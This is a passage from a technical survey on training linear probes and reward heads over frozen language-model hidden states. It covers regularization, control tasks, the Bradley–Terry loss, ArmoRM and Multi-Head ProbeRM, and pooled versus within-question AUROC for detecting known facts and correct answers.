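The formula for *b* shows why. In the worked example with balanced classes, LDA gives a fact at (1, 1) log-odds of 2.125, or an 89% probability that the model knows it. If only 7% of the facts are known, the class shares add log(7/93) = −2.59 to *b*, and the probability falls to 39%. Every score shifts by the same amount, so the ranking and the AUROC stay the same. When the mix of labels is not the only problem, the usual fix is to rescale and shift the scores, using a multiplier and a constant fitted by logistic regression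 on validation data.

### Why training accuracy shows nothing

A linear probe on Llama 3.1 8B has 4,097 adjustable parameters, enough to fit meaningless labels. Thomas Cover's 1965 counting theorem gives the exact limit.

If three points in a plane do not lie on one line, a straight line can separate the positives from the negatives for all eight ways of labelling them. With four points, a line can do this for at most 14 of the 16 labellings. For the corners of a square, the two exceptions are the labellings that make one diagonally opposite pair positive and the other negative.

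The general result concerns *N* points in *d* dimensions, separated by a flat boundary through the origin. The points must be in general position, meaning that they have no special alignments. Cover and Efron state that exactly *C*(*N*, *d*) of the 2ᴺ labellings are then achievable, where

*C*(*N*, *d*) = 2 × [the sum of (*N* − 1 choose *k*) for *k* from 0 to *d* − 1]

When *N* is no larger than *d*, this equals 2ᴺ, so a linear probe can fit every possible labelling. A probe in 4,096 dimensions can therefore fit any labelling of 4,000 such points perfectly, even a random one. The constant *b* adds one more dimension.

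Beyond that point, the share of labellings a linear probe can fit drops abruptly. The approximation in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* gives a share of half when there are twice as many points as dimensions, here about 8,200, and practically zero at 9,000 points.

Aijaz and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation on 5,000 facts, training on four fifths, testing on the remaining fifth, and rotating until every fifth had served as the test set. Each round trained on 4,000 facts, fewer than the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B's hidden states. Perfect training accuracy would therefore have shown nothing about those states, and only the AUROC on the held-out facts is informative.

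### Regularization

When many weight vectors fit the training data perfectly, L2 regularization gives the builder a way to choose among them. It adds a penalty, *λ* times the sum of the squared weights, to the quantity that training minimizes. Training then produces large weights only where they reduce the error by more than they increase the penalty, which makes the probe less likely to fit accidental patterns. The builder has to choose the strength *λ*, like the layer, using validation data.

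Lee and colleagues found that strong regularization helps. Making the penalty 1,000 times as strong raised the average AUROC of their best-layer probes on instruction-tuned models from 0.935 to 0.957. This was a bigger gain than they got on pretrained models by moving from the middle layer to the best one. They also tried whitening, which rescales the hidden states so that every direction has the same variance. AUROC fell from 0.952 to 0.790 because whitening magnifies directions that contain mostly noise.

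### Control tasks

Testing on held-out data shows whether a probe has memorized individual examples, but not whether it has memorized something that appears in both the training and test data, such as a word or a person.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure this. They trained heads to predict each word's part of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. A head can learn these tags only by identifying each word and memorizing its tag. They define a head's selectivity as its part-of-speech accuracy minus its control accuracy.

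| Head | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network beat the linear head by only 0.1 points on the real task and was far better at memorizing, so its advantage may come from memorization. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the input and network during training, did not reliably help, but an L2 penalty of the right strength did.

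Memorization can also distort the choice of layer. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4), perhaps because the word is easier to identify from the first layer's hidden states.

Many papers report a weaker test that shuffles the labels of individual examples. Aijaz et al. and Lee et al. both got an AUROC of about 0.5 this way. When every example has its own random label, nothing learned in training applies to the test set, so a head of any size should score 0.5. The test can reveal a mistake such as choosing the layer by its test score, but it cannot measure memorization. A proper control task for a knowledge probe would give each person in the dataset a random label, use it for every question about that person, and test on new questions about the same people.

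*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict success from hidden states at different positions in a text. Success rates differ between positions, so a probe could score well by detecting only the position. One control shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, which preserves the position's success rate but removes any other link between states and labels. The real probes had a higher AUROC than this control in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B.

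*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that control tasks are unnaturally simple because their tags are random. In English, "love" may be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best possible model only memorizes each word's tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy dropped substantially when the hidden states came from a model with random weights. Control accuracy therefore depends on the hidden states as well as on the head's capacity to memorize, so selectivity is most useful for comparing heads on the same hidden states.

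### Is one direction enough?

Every linear probe scores examples along a single direction, its weight vector. Researchers disagree about whether the difference between the class means already captures most of the relevant information, and whether a non-linear head can capture more.

Lee and colleagues argue that the hallucination signal is mostly a single mean shift and that elaborate heads are unnecessary. They tested three pretrained models with seven or eight billion parameters each on three datasets that contain both accurate and hallucinated answers.

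| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.834 |
| LDA with shrinkage | 0.920 |
| Regularized logistic regression | 0.952 |
| Small neural network | 0.952 |
| Linear probe after removing the mean difference | 0.499 |

Shrinkage LDA closes 73% of the gap between the difference of means and logistic regression. Lee and colleagues conclude that most of the apparent complexity comes from the difficulty of estimating the covariance.

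The drop to 0.499 is weaker evidence than it looks, because removing the mean difference leaves both groups with the same average in every remaining direction, which gives a linear probe almost nothing to use. The same thing happens in the worked example, where the difference of means alone gives 0.75 and removing that direction leaves 0.5, yet the two coordinates together can reach 0.93. The remainder cannot separate the groups by itself, but a probe can use it to cancel noise in the direction that does. In Lee and colleagues' data, 100 randomly chosen coordinates gave an AUROC of 0.840, about the same as the mean difference, so the information is also spread across many coordinates.

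The neural network result is better evidence. The network scored within 0.002 of logistic regression in all nine combinations of model and dataset, which is a good reason to think a linear head is enough for answers of this kind.

A linear probe may not be enough for answers that models write themselves. Bhandari and colleagues found that small non-linear heads beat LDA by 0.05 to 0.10 AUROC on such answers. They had too much training data for a badly estimated covariance to explain the gap. However, their labels depend on both the answer and an appended word, which may favour a non-linear head. Lee and colleagues cite 2025 work by Liang and Wang in which neural networks did better at detecting errors token by token in free text, and attribute the disagreement to the different setting.

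Their own small test supports that reading. They computed the mean difference from the supplied answers and used it to score 817 answers that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had written. The AUROC was 0.477, no better than guessing, and the direction was almost perpendicular to the mean difference computed from the model's own answers. Their case for simple heads therefore applies to supplied answers, and whether it extends to generated ones is still an open question.

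Regularized logistic regression is the sensible first probe because it takes little compute and is hard to beat without a lot of data. A builder can then train a small neural network on the same hidden states, but it is worth keeping only if it beats logistic regression on held-out questions and does not show a similar gain on a control task.

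## Training a reward head on frozen features

A probe for correctness can serve as a reward head, since it gives every answer a score. Most reward heads instead learn from comparisons between a better and a worse answer to the same question. If the backbone is frozen and the head is linear, this comparison cancels whatever the two answers' hidden states have in common, which may include the model's knowledge of the subject.

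### From comparisons to a loss

A linear reward head computes

*r* = *w* · *h* + *b*

where *h* is the hidden state at the end of the question and answer. To train it on comparisons, researchers need a formula that turns two scores into the probability that one answer is better. They usually take it from a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, whose model of paired comparisons people also use to rank sports teams. Each competitor has a positive strength, and its chance of beating an opponent is its own strength divided by the sum of the two. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) writes the strength as exp(*r*), so that the score *r* can be any number. If the better answer scores *r*₊ and the worse one *r*₋, then

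P(better answer wins) = exp(*r*₊) / (exp(*r*₊) + exp(*r*₋)) = σ(*r*₊ − *r*₋)

where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*z*)). The Bradley–Terry loss is −log of this probability. It equals log 2, or about 0.693, when the two scores are the same, and approaches zero as the better answer pulls ahead.

An answer in a training set usually appears in only one comparison, whereas a sports team plays many games. The answer's strength therefore has to be estimated from its features, which here are the coordinates of its hidden state. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts such answers with the chatbots in a public ranking, where 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models are enough to estimate a separate strength for each one from its wins and losses.

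Substituting the linear head into the formula gives

*r*₊ − *r*₋ = (*w* · *h*₊ + *b*) − (*w* · *h*₋ + *b*) = *w* · (*h*₊ − *h*₋)

The constant *b* cancels. Writing *d* for the difference *h*₊ − *h*₋, the loss is

loss = −log σ(*w* · *d*)

This is logistic regression with *d* as the input, a positive label for every example and no constant term, a result that Sun and colleagues trace to Springall's 1973 work. Software that fits linear probes can therefore fit reward heads too. If it requires two classes, the builder can reverse the sign of half the differences and label those negative, which leaves the loss unchanged.

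With an L2 penalty there is exactly one best *w*, and Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, derive a formula for it. If the penalty is *λ*/2 times the sum of the squared weights, the best *w* satisfies

*w* = (1/*λ*) × the average of (1 − *p*) *d* over all pairs

where *p* = σ(*w* · *d*) is the probability the head gives to the correct ordering. The weight vector is thus an average of the differences between better and worse answers, in which the pairs that the head orders least confidently count most. Any feature that tends to differ between the two sides can enter this average, whether or not it has anything to do with truth.

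### A worked example

Suppose hidden states had three coordinates. The first measures how well the answer fits what the model associates with the question, and the second measures how vague the wording is. The third is 5 for a familiar subject and 0 for an unfamiliar one. For one question about a familiar subject, the better answer has *h*₊ = (2, 1, 5) and the worse one has *h*₋ = (1, 1.5, 5). The head's current weights are *w* = (1, −1, 0), and *b* is zero.

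The better answer scores 2 − 1 = 1 and the worse one scores 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so the margin is 1.5. The head gives the correct ordering a probability of σ(1.5) ≈ 0.82, and the loss is −log 0.82 ≈ 0.20.

Training then moves *w* in the direction (1 − *p*)*d*. Here *d* = (1, −0.5, 0), so with a step size of 1 the change is 0.18 × (1, −0.5, 0), and the new weights are about (1.18, −1.09, 0). The margin rises to 1.73 and the loss falls to 0.16.

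The third weight did not move, because both answers have a 5 in the third coordinate. If that weight had started at 10, the scores would have been 51 and 49.5, with the same margin of 1.5 and the same loss. A pair whose answers agree on a coordinate provides no information about what that coordinate's weight should be.

### What same-question pairs cannot teach

A linear head cannot learn an additive "I know this subject" feature from pairs in which the feature is equally strong for both answers, because it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. If the head reads the hidden state at the last prompt token, which is the same for both answers, the two answers always get the same score and the loss stays at 0.693 however long training continues.

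Part of this result applies to heads of any kind. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, proves that adding any function of the prompt to the reward leaves all the Bradley–Terry probabilities unchanged. A head's scores are therefore comparable only between answers to the same question. If "Canberra" scores 2 and an answer to another question scores −1, "Canberra" is not necessarily more likely to be right.

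If both answers always agree on a feature, an ordinary L2 penalty will shrink its weight to zero, but without a penalty the weight keeps its random starting value. When the answers agree in only some pairs, the result is even less predictable. Li and colleagues trained linear heads to prefer a human-written image caption to an altered copy, and in two thirds of their pairs the copy was exactly as long as the original. The scores still correlated with length, but in opposite directions on different backbones. The head on a backbone with two billion parameters tended to score short answers higher (a correlation of −0.57), while the head on one with eight billion tended to score long answers higher (+0.44).

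There are at least two ways around the cancellation. First, the two hidden states may contain different amounts of the feature. If a familiarity feature is active for "Canberra" as an answer to the question but not for "Sydney", it differs within the pair, and a linear head can learn it. Second, a non-linear head can use a shared feature to change the weight it gives other features, for example by relying on the first coordinate only when the third is 5.

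The third way is to compare answers to different questions. Sun and colleagues find no inherent advantage in restricting comparisons to a single prompt, and Li and colleagues compare every better caption in a batch of eight with every worse one, so that 56 of the 64 comparisons involve different images. A right answer about a known subject and a wrong answer about an unknown one differ in the third coordinate. But if every question supplies one right answer and one wrong one, right answers about unknown subjects are compared with wrong answers about known ones just as often, so the coordinate favours the wrong answer as often as the right one. Mixing questions teaches the head "I know this subject" mainly when more of the right answers come from known subjects.

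A head trained on comparisons across questions can also fail to learn the quality of an answer. Li and colleagues show this with a simplified model in which a caption has a topic and is correct with probability *η*, whatever the topic. If the worse captions come from other images, correct captions are equally common among the better and worse captions, so the best possible score measures only how well the topic fits the image. If each caption is instead paired with a copy whose correctness has been switched, both have the same topic, and the best score is higher for the correct version by log(*η*/(1 − *η*)), which is 1.39 when 80% of the originals are correct. In a corresponding experiment, they trained a whole model using only captions from other images as the worse captions. It ordered 99% of such pairs correctly but scored 55.9% on a general benchmark, slightly below the untrained model's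 56.3%.

### Labels on single answers

The alternative is to label each answer separately and use ordinary logistic regression, as for a linear probe. The loss then depends on the score itself, so nothing cancels. Suppose 90% of the answers about known subjects are right, and 10% of those about unknown subjects. A head that used only the third coordinate would learn a weight of 0.88 and a constant of −2.2. It would give every answer about a known subject a 90% chance of being right, regardless of its content.

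A head trained on single-answer labels can learn this feature, but the builder can prevent this by including equal numbers of right and wrong answers to each question. The third coordinate then no longer predicts the label on its own. Whether to balance the answers this way depends on the head's purpose. A head that only chooses between answers to one question gains nothing from the feature, because the feature raises all their scores equally. A head that decides whether to show a user an answer can gain a lot, but its AUROC may then depend little on the answers themselves.

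Single-answer ratings can also contain more information than comparisons. A comparison between answers rated 1 and 5 gives the same label as one between answers rated 2 and 3. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) used two versions of one dataset, one with ratings and the other with preferences between the same answers. Models trained to predict the ratings did much better. This advantage should be smaller for correctness, because answers marked only "right" or "wrong" have no degrees of quality for a comparison to leave out.

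### ArmoRM and its nineteen heads

Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, built ArmoRM, an influential early reward model trained on ratings of single answers. It has 19 linear heads on the final hidden state of Llama 3 8B, each trained to predict a different kind of rating. They took the ratings from eight datasets and rescaled them to run from 0 to 1. Few answers had all 19 ratings, so the loss for each answer included only the ratings it had. Because the backbone was frozen, they could save the hidden states once and fit all the heads on a CPU.

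One head predicts truthfulness and another predicts honesty, both as rated by GPT-4, which assessed written answers against a rubric. Another head predicts correctness as rated by human annotators. Wang, Xiong and colleagues kept it separate from truthfulness because the judges and rubrics were different. The honesty head is the easiest to misread, because it predicts the honesty rating GPT-4 would give from text alone, without access to the answering model's beliefs.

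ArmoRM combines its 19 scores into a single reward by taking a weighted average. A small neural network computes the weights from the hidden state at the end of the prompt and is trained on comparisons with the Bradley–Terry loss. This is a practical example of the second way around the cancellation. The prompt's hidden state is the same for both answers, so it adds nothing to the margin between them, but it can determine which heads count most. For example, the network could give truthfulness more weight than safety when the question is factual.

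Most of the 19 scores rose with the length of the answer, so Wang, Xiong and colleagues subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each one. They chose the multiple so that the adjusted score did not correlate with verbosity in a reference dataset. This removes the average relationship in that dataset, but length may still affect the scores on other data.

ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, a benchmark of comparisons between answers. The Bradley–Terry model that provided its backbone scored 83.6, and a reward model with 340 billion weights scored 89.3. The result is good evidence for the whole design but little evidence about the truthfulness head, because RewardBench combines chat, safety and reasoning and tests the weighted sum of all the heads.

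A linear head does not show where the backbone computes what the head uses. The head's score splits exactly into contributions from each part of each layer, and *reward-lens* calculated these for ArmoRM. The last feed-forward block was among the ten largest contributors for at least 192 of 200 answer pairs in each category. *reward-lens* then replaced each part's output with its output for the other answer in the pair and measured how much the score changed. The size of a part's contribution did not predict the size of this change (the average rank correlation was −0.03), though this test used only one pair per category.

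### Multi-Head ProbeRM

*Multi-Head ProbeRM*, published in November 2026, updates this approach. Its five heads score accuracy, compliance with instructions, clarity, coverage and fidelity to the context. The first training stage adapts Qwen3 with the Bradley–Terry loss, and the second trains the heads on ratings of 18,800 single answers. DeepSeek-4.1-flash and GPT-6.1-Sol rated every answer from 1 to 5 on each quality, and the heads learn to predict the average of the two ratings.

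The input to the heads combines six layers. From each layer it takes the hidden state at the end of the answer and the average hidden state over the answer's tokens, and it standardizes every coordinate. Each head computes

score = 1 + 4σ(*w* · *z* + *b*)

where *z* is the standardized input, so that the score always lies between 1 and 5. The second-stage loss, Smooth L1, grows with the square of small errors but only in proportion to large ones, which limits the influence of odd ratings. The average of the five scores is the reward.

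*z* has 30,720 coordinates for the smaller Qwen3 model and 49,152 for the larger one. Both figures exceed the number of training answers, so the head could reach low training error without generalizing to new answers. Training therefore stops when the loss on answers to 600 held-out pairs no longer improves.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | Choosing the best of several answers | 68.2% | 69.5% |
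| JudgeBench | Telling correct answers from incorrect ones | 61.5% | 65.3% |
| RM-Bench | Noticing small errors despite changes in style | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| xf-edu-preference | Agreeing with teachers' preferences | 61.5% | 64.4% |
| Average | | 66.0% | 68.1% |

The larger model has a higher average than the other reward models in the comparison, including ArmoRM at 60.0%. JudgeBench comes closest to testing whether a head detects correctness. Guessing between two answers would score 50% on it, so 61.5% and 65.3% are modest results.

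In another test, DeepSeek-4.1-flash rewrote 200 good answers to make them less accurate, and people checked the changes. The accuracy head's score fell in 88% of cases, by an average of 0.15 on the five-point scale. When the rewriting damaged clarity instead, the clarity score fell every time, by an average of 0.93. The clarity edits may have been more drastic, so the two drops are not directly comparable, but the accuracy head still reacts only slightly to the errors it is meant to detect. Damaging clarity also lowered the compliance score by 0.86, so the heads overlap in what they measure.

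### What the adapted backbone contributes

ArmoRM, like Multi-Head ProbeRM, uses a frozen backbone that earlier training had already adapted to human preferences, so their success is weaker evidence about the original instruction-tuned model. To learn about that model, researchers have to fit the same heads to its hidden states.

*Multi-Head ProbeRM* also tested heads on the original Qwen3, without the first stage of adaptation. The average fell from 66.0% to 64.7% for the smaller model and from 68.1% to 66.0% for the larger one, so most of what the heads use was already available in the original model. These heads still scored higher than the reward model produced by the first stage alone, which averaged 61.3% and 62.5%. The ratings from two strong language models seem to have contributed more than the adaptation, although the heads also had access to more layers.

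In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found still less benefit from adaptation. They trained linear heads on frozen Qwen3 models of four sizes to predict whether an answer met a written criterion, with labels from GPT-4o. They then fine-tuned each model to produce GPT-4o's verdicts itself, froze it again and trained new heads. Across two datasets, the new heads did slightly worse than the original ones in six of eight comparisons and better only for the smallest model, which has 0.6 billion weights. Many of the criteria concern completeness or format, so this is evidence more about judging answers in general than about detecting truth.

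### What freezing costs

Training the backbone along with the head might make the label easier to predict. *IntelliAsk* tested how much this helps, using OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b as the backbone. The labels were experts' ratings of questions that reviewers ask about scientific papers, and they covered effort, use of evidence and grounding in the paper.

| Head and input | Frozen backbone | Trainable backbone |
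|---|---|---|
| Standard neural network, no pooling | 62% | 63% |
| Standard neural network, last 50 tokens pooled | 65% | 67% |
| Small Transformer, no pooling | 69% | 70% |
| Small Transformer, last 50 tokens pooled | 72% | 73% |

Freezing the backbone lowered scores by one or two points, while replacing the head's standard network with a small Transformer raised them by six or seven. The drop from freezing is too small to measure reliably with only 572 labelled questions, since even a test on all of them would leave a standard error of about two points for each quality. Such a small collection also gives a trainable backbone little to learn from. Some of the Transformer's gain may come from evaluation done in the larger head rather than in the frozen model.

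With other data, freezing can reduce accuracy more. Li and colleagues used 15,000 pairs from RLAIF-V, a curated collection of preferences between answers about images. On the five benchmark categories they use to compare heads, a linear head on a frozen two-billion-weight model scored 54.4%, and training the whole model raised this to 61.3%. The head on the frozen model had ordered only 55% of new RLAIF-V pairs correctly, so it could use little in the hidden states to predict these preferences. When the worse answer was a caption with one detail changed, a head on a frozen model ordered 82% of new pairs correctly.

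The hidden states of a small frozen model may contain little that a reward head can use. *OR Else* (2026) trained a neural network of about a million weights on the hidden states of Llama 3.2 1B, using 8,000 preference pairs. After three passes through the data, the network ordered only 60–61% of its training pairs correctly. Longer training might have raised that figure, but perhaps only because the network would have memorized the pairs.

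The performance lost by freezing the backbone therefore measures how much information about the label is missing from the features, at least for a given head and dataset. If almost no performance is lost, the features already contain what the head needs to predict the label, though not necessarily the property the label is meant to represent.

### A head that learned who wrote the text

An October 2026 experiment by Li and colleagues shows how badly this can go wrong. They tried to train a linear head on a frozen vision-language model, which processes images as well as text, to prefer accurate descriptions. In one version, they labeled a person's caption as better than a model's caption for the same image. This seems a sensible way to get labels, since people make fewer mistakes about what a picture shows.

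The head scored 0.360 on Multimodal RewardBench, where guessing gives 0.5. In all four settings Li and colleagues tried, it also chose captions with more invented objects than a random choice would have. They conclude that it had learned to tell human authors from machine ones. Both answers in a benchmark pair come from models, so this distinction was useless there, and what remained of it led the head to choose the worse answer more often than not.

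The formula for *w* explains the failure. Human and machine captions differ in length, style and vocabulary in almost every pair, but they differ in accuracy in only some. The average difference therefore mostly reflects whether a human or a machine wrote the caption, and training gave the head no signal for separating that from accuracy. Li and colleagues kept the same backbone and kind of head but changed the pairs, using the model's own caption as the better answer and an altered copy as the worse one. The score rose to 0.689.

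A benchmark score does not always reveal differences between reward heads. Li and colleagues trained two heads on separate parts of the same collection of altered captions. In one part, the changes noticeably lowered the match between caption and image, as measured by the model CLIP, and in the other they did not. The heads scored 59.7% and 60.3% on the main benchmark's five comparison categories. On a second benchmark, one head scored 72.0% at spotting hallucinations and 63.4% at reasoning, while the other scored 78.4% and 56.8%.

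A text-only head can fail in the same way. If the right answers come from an encyclopedia and the wrong ones from Llama, the head may learn to recognize encyclopedia prose. It is safer to sample both answers to a question from the same model and match their length and format. But then a question supplies a pair only if the model's samples include both a right and a wrong answer. This excludes most facts the model doesn't know, so the head would learn mostly from facts the model knows imperfectly.

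## How well heads separate known from unknown and right from wrong

Researchers use heads for two tasks that are easy to confuse. The first is predicting whether the model knows the answer before the model writes anything. The second is judging whether a written answer is right. Published AUROCs for both tasks mostly fall between 0.7 and 0.95. But a head that does well at the first task can be nearly useless at the second, and the usual way of computing AUROC does not show this.

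### Predicting whether the model knows a fact

Aijaz and colleagues report some of the highest figures for separating known from unknown facts. On 5,000 facts per model, their best probes at the last prompt token reached an AUROC of 0.953 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.923 for Gemma-4-12B and 0.890 for Gemma-4-31B. Question length alone gave at most 0.58. When they resampled the facts for Gemma-4-31B so that known and unknown questions had matching lengths, the probe still reached 0.831.

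The AUROC falls as the models get larger, and Aijaz and colleagues suggest that a larger model's knowledge is harder to detect with a linear function. Three models from two families are too few to establish this. Detecting an upcoming hedge could also raise the AUROC more for Llama, which hedges on about half of the Arabic facts it doesn't know, than for the two Gemma models, which hedge on only about 5%. The Gemma results are therefore better evidence that the hidden states separate known from unknown facts. A larger model also knows more obscure facts, which may be harder to tell apart from the ones it doesn't know.

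All three figures compare only known facts with facts the model never got right, leaving out the weak ones. How much this matters depends on what the probe is used for. For Gemma-4-31B, 12.9% of the Arabic facts are known and 83.1% are unknown, which leaves 4% weak. If the probe scored weak facts just like unknown ones, its AUROC for separating unknown facts from all the others would fall from 0.890 to about 0.80, because weak facts make up almost a quarter of those others. If it scored weak facts just like known ones, its AUROC for separating known facts from all the others would fall only to about 0.87, because weak facts make up less than 5% of the facts that aren't known.

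Such a probe is attractive because it is fast. Sampling eight answers to every question in the full collection took Gemma-4-12B about 39 hours on a machine with eight GPUs, while one pass to record the hidden states takes less than an hour. Aijaz and colleagues estimate that using the probe first, and then sampling four answers only for the roughly 12% of facts that it does not confidently mark as unknown, would reduce the total to about three hours. They did not test this procedure, and the estimate assumes that the probe works as well on the full collection as on the extremes.

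### Predicting whether the next answer will be right

A head can also predict, from the question alone, whether the answer the model is about to give will be correct. Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, did this with six open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. They had each model answer tens of thousands of TriviaQA questions, always choosing the most probable next token. For each model, they used the difference between its mean hidden states on the questions it got right and those it got wrong as a direction for predicting correctness. They then applied that direction, without retraining, to five other question sets.

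| Questions | Example | Lowest AUROC | Highest AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (new questions) | Name of the four holy books of Hinduism | 0.734 | 0.826 |
| Cities | Country that Hungerford is in | 0.732 | 0.880 |
| Notable people | Birth year of Thabo Mbeki | 0.680 | 0.825 |
| Simple arithmetic | 5 plus 2 | 0.782 | 0.858 |
| Olympic medals | Winner of the men's team gymnastics in 1948 | 0.586 | 0.770 |
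| GSM8K | Word problem with several steps | 0.499 | 0.601 |

The direction transfers well to cities, people and simple sums, less well to medals, and hardly at all to GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that factual correctness and correctness in mathematical reasoning lie along different directions. Since simple sums transfer, the difficulty is probably with multi-step problems rather than with numbers. At the end of the question, the model has not yet done the steps in which it might go wrong. The GSM8K score stayed near chance however many trivia questions they used for training. Directions trained on GSM8K itself did better, so the hidden states contain some information about success on these problems.

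The direction was already fairly good when trained on 160 trivia questions, and with 2,560 it matched the one trained on all 48,540. However, on TriviaQA itself, a predictor that used only another company's text embedding of the question beat the probe for all six models (0.834 to 0.898). That predictor transferred less well to the other factual questions, so the probe does detect something more general, but much of what determines success on trivia is visible in the question.

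On questions about birth years, the highest and lowest scores are what one would expect if the probe measured how familiar Mistral 7B is with the person. The highest-scoring right answers were about Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. The model's answer about A. A. Milne also scored high, though it gave his birth year as 1892 instead of 1882. The lowest scores were on questions to which the model replied that it did not know, which the training labels counted as wrong. Familiarity usually goes with a right answer, but a model can be familiar with a person and still get the birth year wrong.

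The largest model, Llama 3.3 70B, had the highest AUROC on trivia and medals and tied for the highest on cities, but was near the bottom on people. Aijaz and colleagues found the opposite trend. The two studies used different facts, labels and ways of fitting the weights, and neither varied size alone, so they don't show whether larger models are easier or harder to probe.

### Judging an answer that the model has written

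Once the answer is available, a head can use it as well as the question. In 2024, Orgad and colleagues measured how much this adds in instruction-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. The signal was strong right after the prompt, weakened as the model wrote, then peaked at the exact answer. Applying the head at the exact answer instead of the end of the question raised the AUROC by less than 0.1 on trivia but by at least 0.2 on mathematics, where much more depends on what the model writes.

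They also found that some errors are much easier to predict than others. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and sorted the questions by how the answers were distributed. A probe on the hidden states of the model's most probable answer had an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.90 for identifying questions whose samples included more than ten different answers. The AUROC was only 0.59 to 0.67 for questions on which the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time. Such heads are therefore probably better at catching guesses than consistent mistakes.

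Most real answers are longer than a name or a number and mix true claims with false ones. Han, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation*, trained heads to score each claim separately. A model writes a text of up to 512 tokens, and GPT-4o mini splits it into self-contained claims. Each claim is run through a model by itself, and the head turns the hidden state at the claim's last token into a probability that the claim is true. The head gave a probability of 0.48 to the false claim that the linguist Alexander Vovin was a fellow of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. The training labels came from automatic checkers that search for supporting documents. Han and colleagues trained the heads on texts about varied topics and tested them on biographies of 30 people.

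The main alternative to a head is to have the model write more responses and check whether they agree with the claim. On Llama 3.1 405B, a method that compares claims across ten extra responses detected false claims about as well as the head but took roughly 100 times as much computation. The head needs only one pass per claim. Both methods need another model to split the text into claims.

The AUROC rose steadily with the size of the model that supplied the hidden states.

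| Model supplying the hidden states | Claims it wrote itself | Claims written by GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.726 | 0.625 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.736 | 0.653 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.745 | 0.691 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.758 | 0.708 |

On claims that the models wrote themselves, the head on the largest model scored only 0.032 higher than the head on the smallest, although the largest model has 135 times as many weights. The two heads also differed in other ways, because each model wrote different claims and the largest model's head had about three times as much training data. The last column is a better test of size because all four heads scored text from the same source. The gain there was 0.083. But on ChatGPT biographies that people had checked, the head on the 70B model scored 0.650, lower than the 0.689 of the head on the 3B model.

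A head can also judge text using a different model from the one that wrote it. On claims written by the 405B model, a head on the 70B model reached 0.773, slightly higher than the 405B model's own head. This means much of what these heads detect is also available to models that did not write the text.

### An easy question and a hard one

Suppose a model answers an easy question and a hard question ten times each. It gets the easy one right nine times and the hard one right once. A head scores every answer to the easy question 1 and every answer to the hard question 0, without using the answers themselves.

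The ten right answers and ten wrong ones make 100 pairs, each with one right and one wrong answer. The AUROC counts one point for each pair in which the right answer scores higher and half a point for each tie.

| Right answer from | Wrong answer from | Pairs | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy question | Hard question | 81 | 81 |
| Easy question | Easy question | 9 | 4.5 |
| Hard question | Hard question | 9 | 4.5 |
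| Hard question | Easy question | 1 | 0 |

The head gets 90 points, so its pooled AUROC, computed over all the answers, is 0.90. Within each question its AUROC is 0.50, because all the pairs are ties. A head that ranked the wrong answers to each question above the right ones would still have a pooled AUROC of 0.81 if it ranked all the answers to the easy question above all those to the hard one.

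Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, puts this in a formula:

pooled AUROC = *λ* × (within-question AUROC) + (1 − *λ*) × (between-question AUROC)

where *λ* is the share of right–wrong pairs in which both answers are to the same question. In the example, *λ* is 0.18, the within-question AUROC is 0.50 and the between-question AUROC is 81/82, which again gives 0.90. A score that depends only on the question always has a within-question AUROC of exactly 0.50.

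*λ* shrinks quickly as the number of questions grows. With 500 questions of each kind, the right and wrong answers would form 25 million pairs, only 9,000 of them within a question, and the pooled AUROC would still be 0.90. Pairs within a question are also rare in real data. In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026), a study of how certain models are of each token, 99.05% of the pairs on average combined answers to different questions. One score, based on the gap between logits, had an AUROC of 0.801 on those pairs and 0.583 on pairs from the same question. The pooled AUROC was 0.799, which barely reflects the weaker result.

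The between-question figure matters when the head is used to decide which questions to send to a search engine, and the within-question figure when it is used to choose among answers to one question.

### Which published figures are pooled

Every AUROC given so far in this section for heads that predict knowledge or correctness is pooled. The probes of Aijaz and colleagues give each fact a single score, so they can only compare different questions, which is all their task requires. The same is true of the value head of Kadavath and colleagues, which reached an AUROC of 0.864 on trivia. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used one answer per question, which makes *λ* zero.

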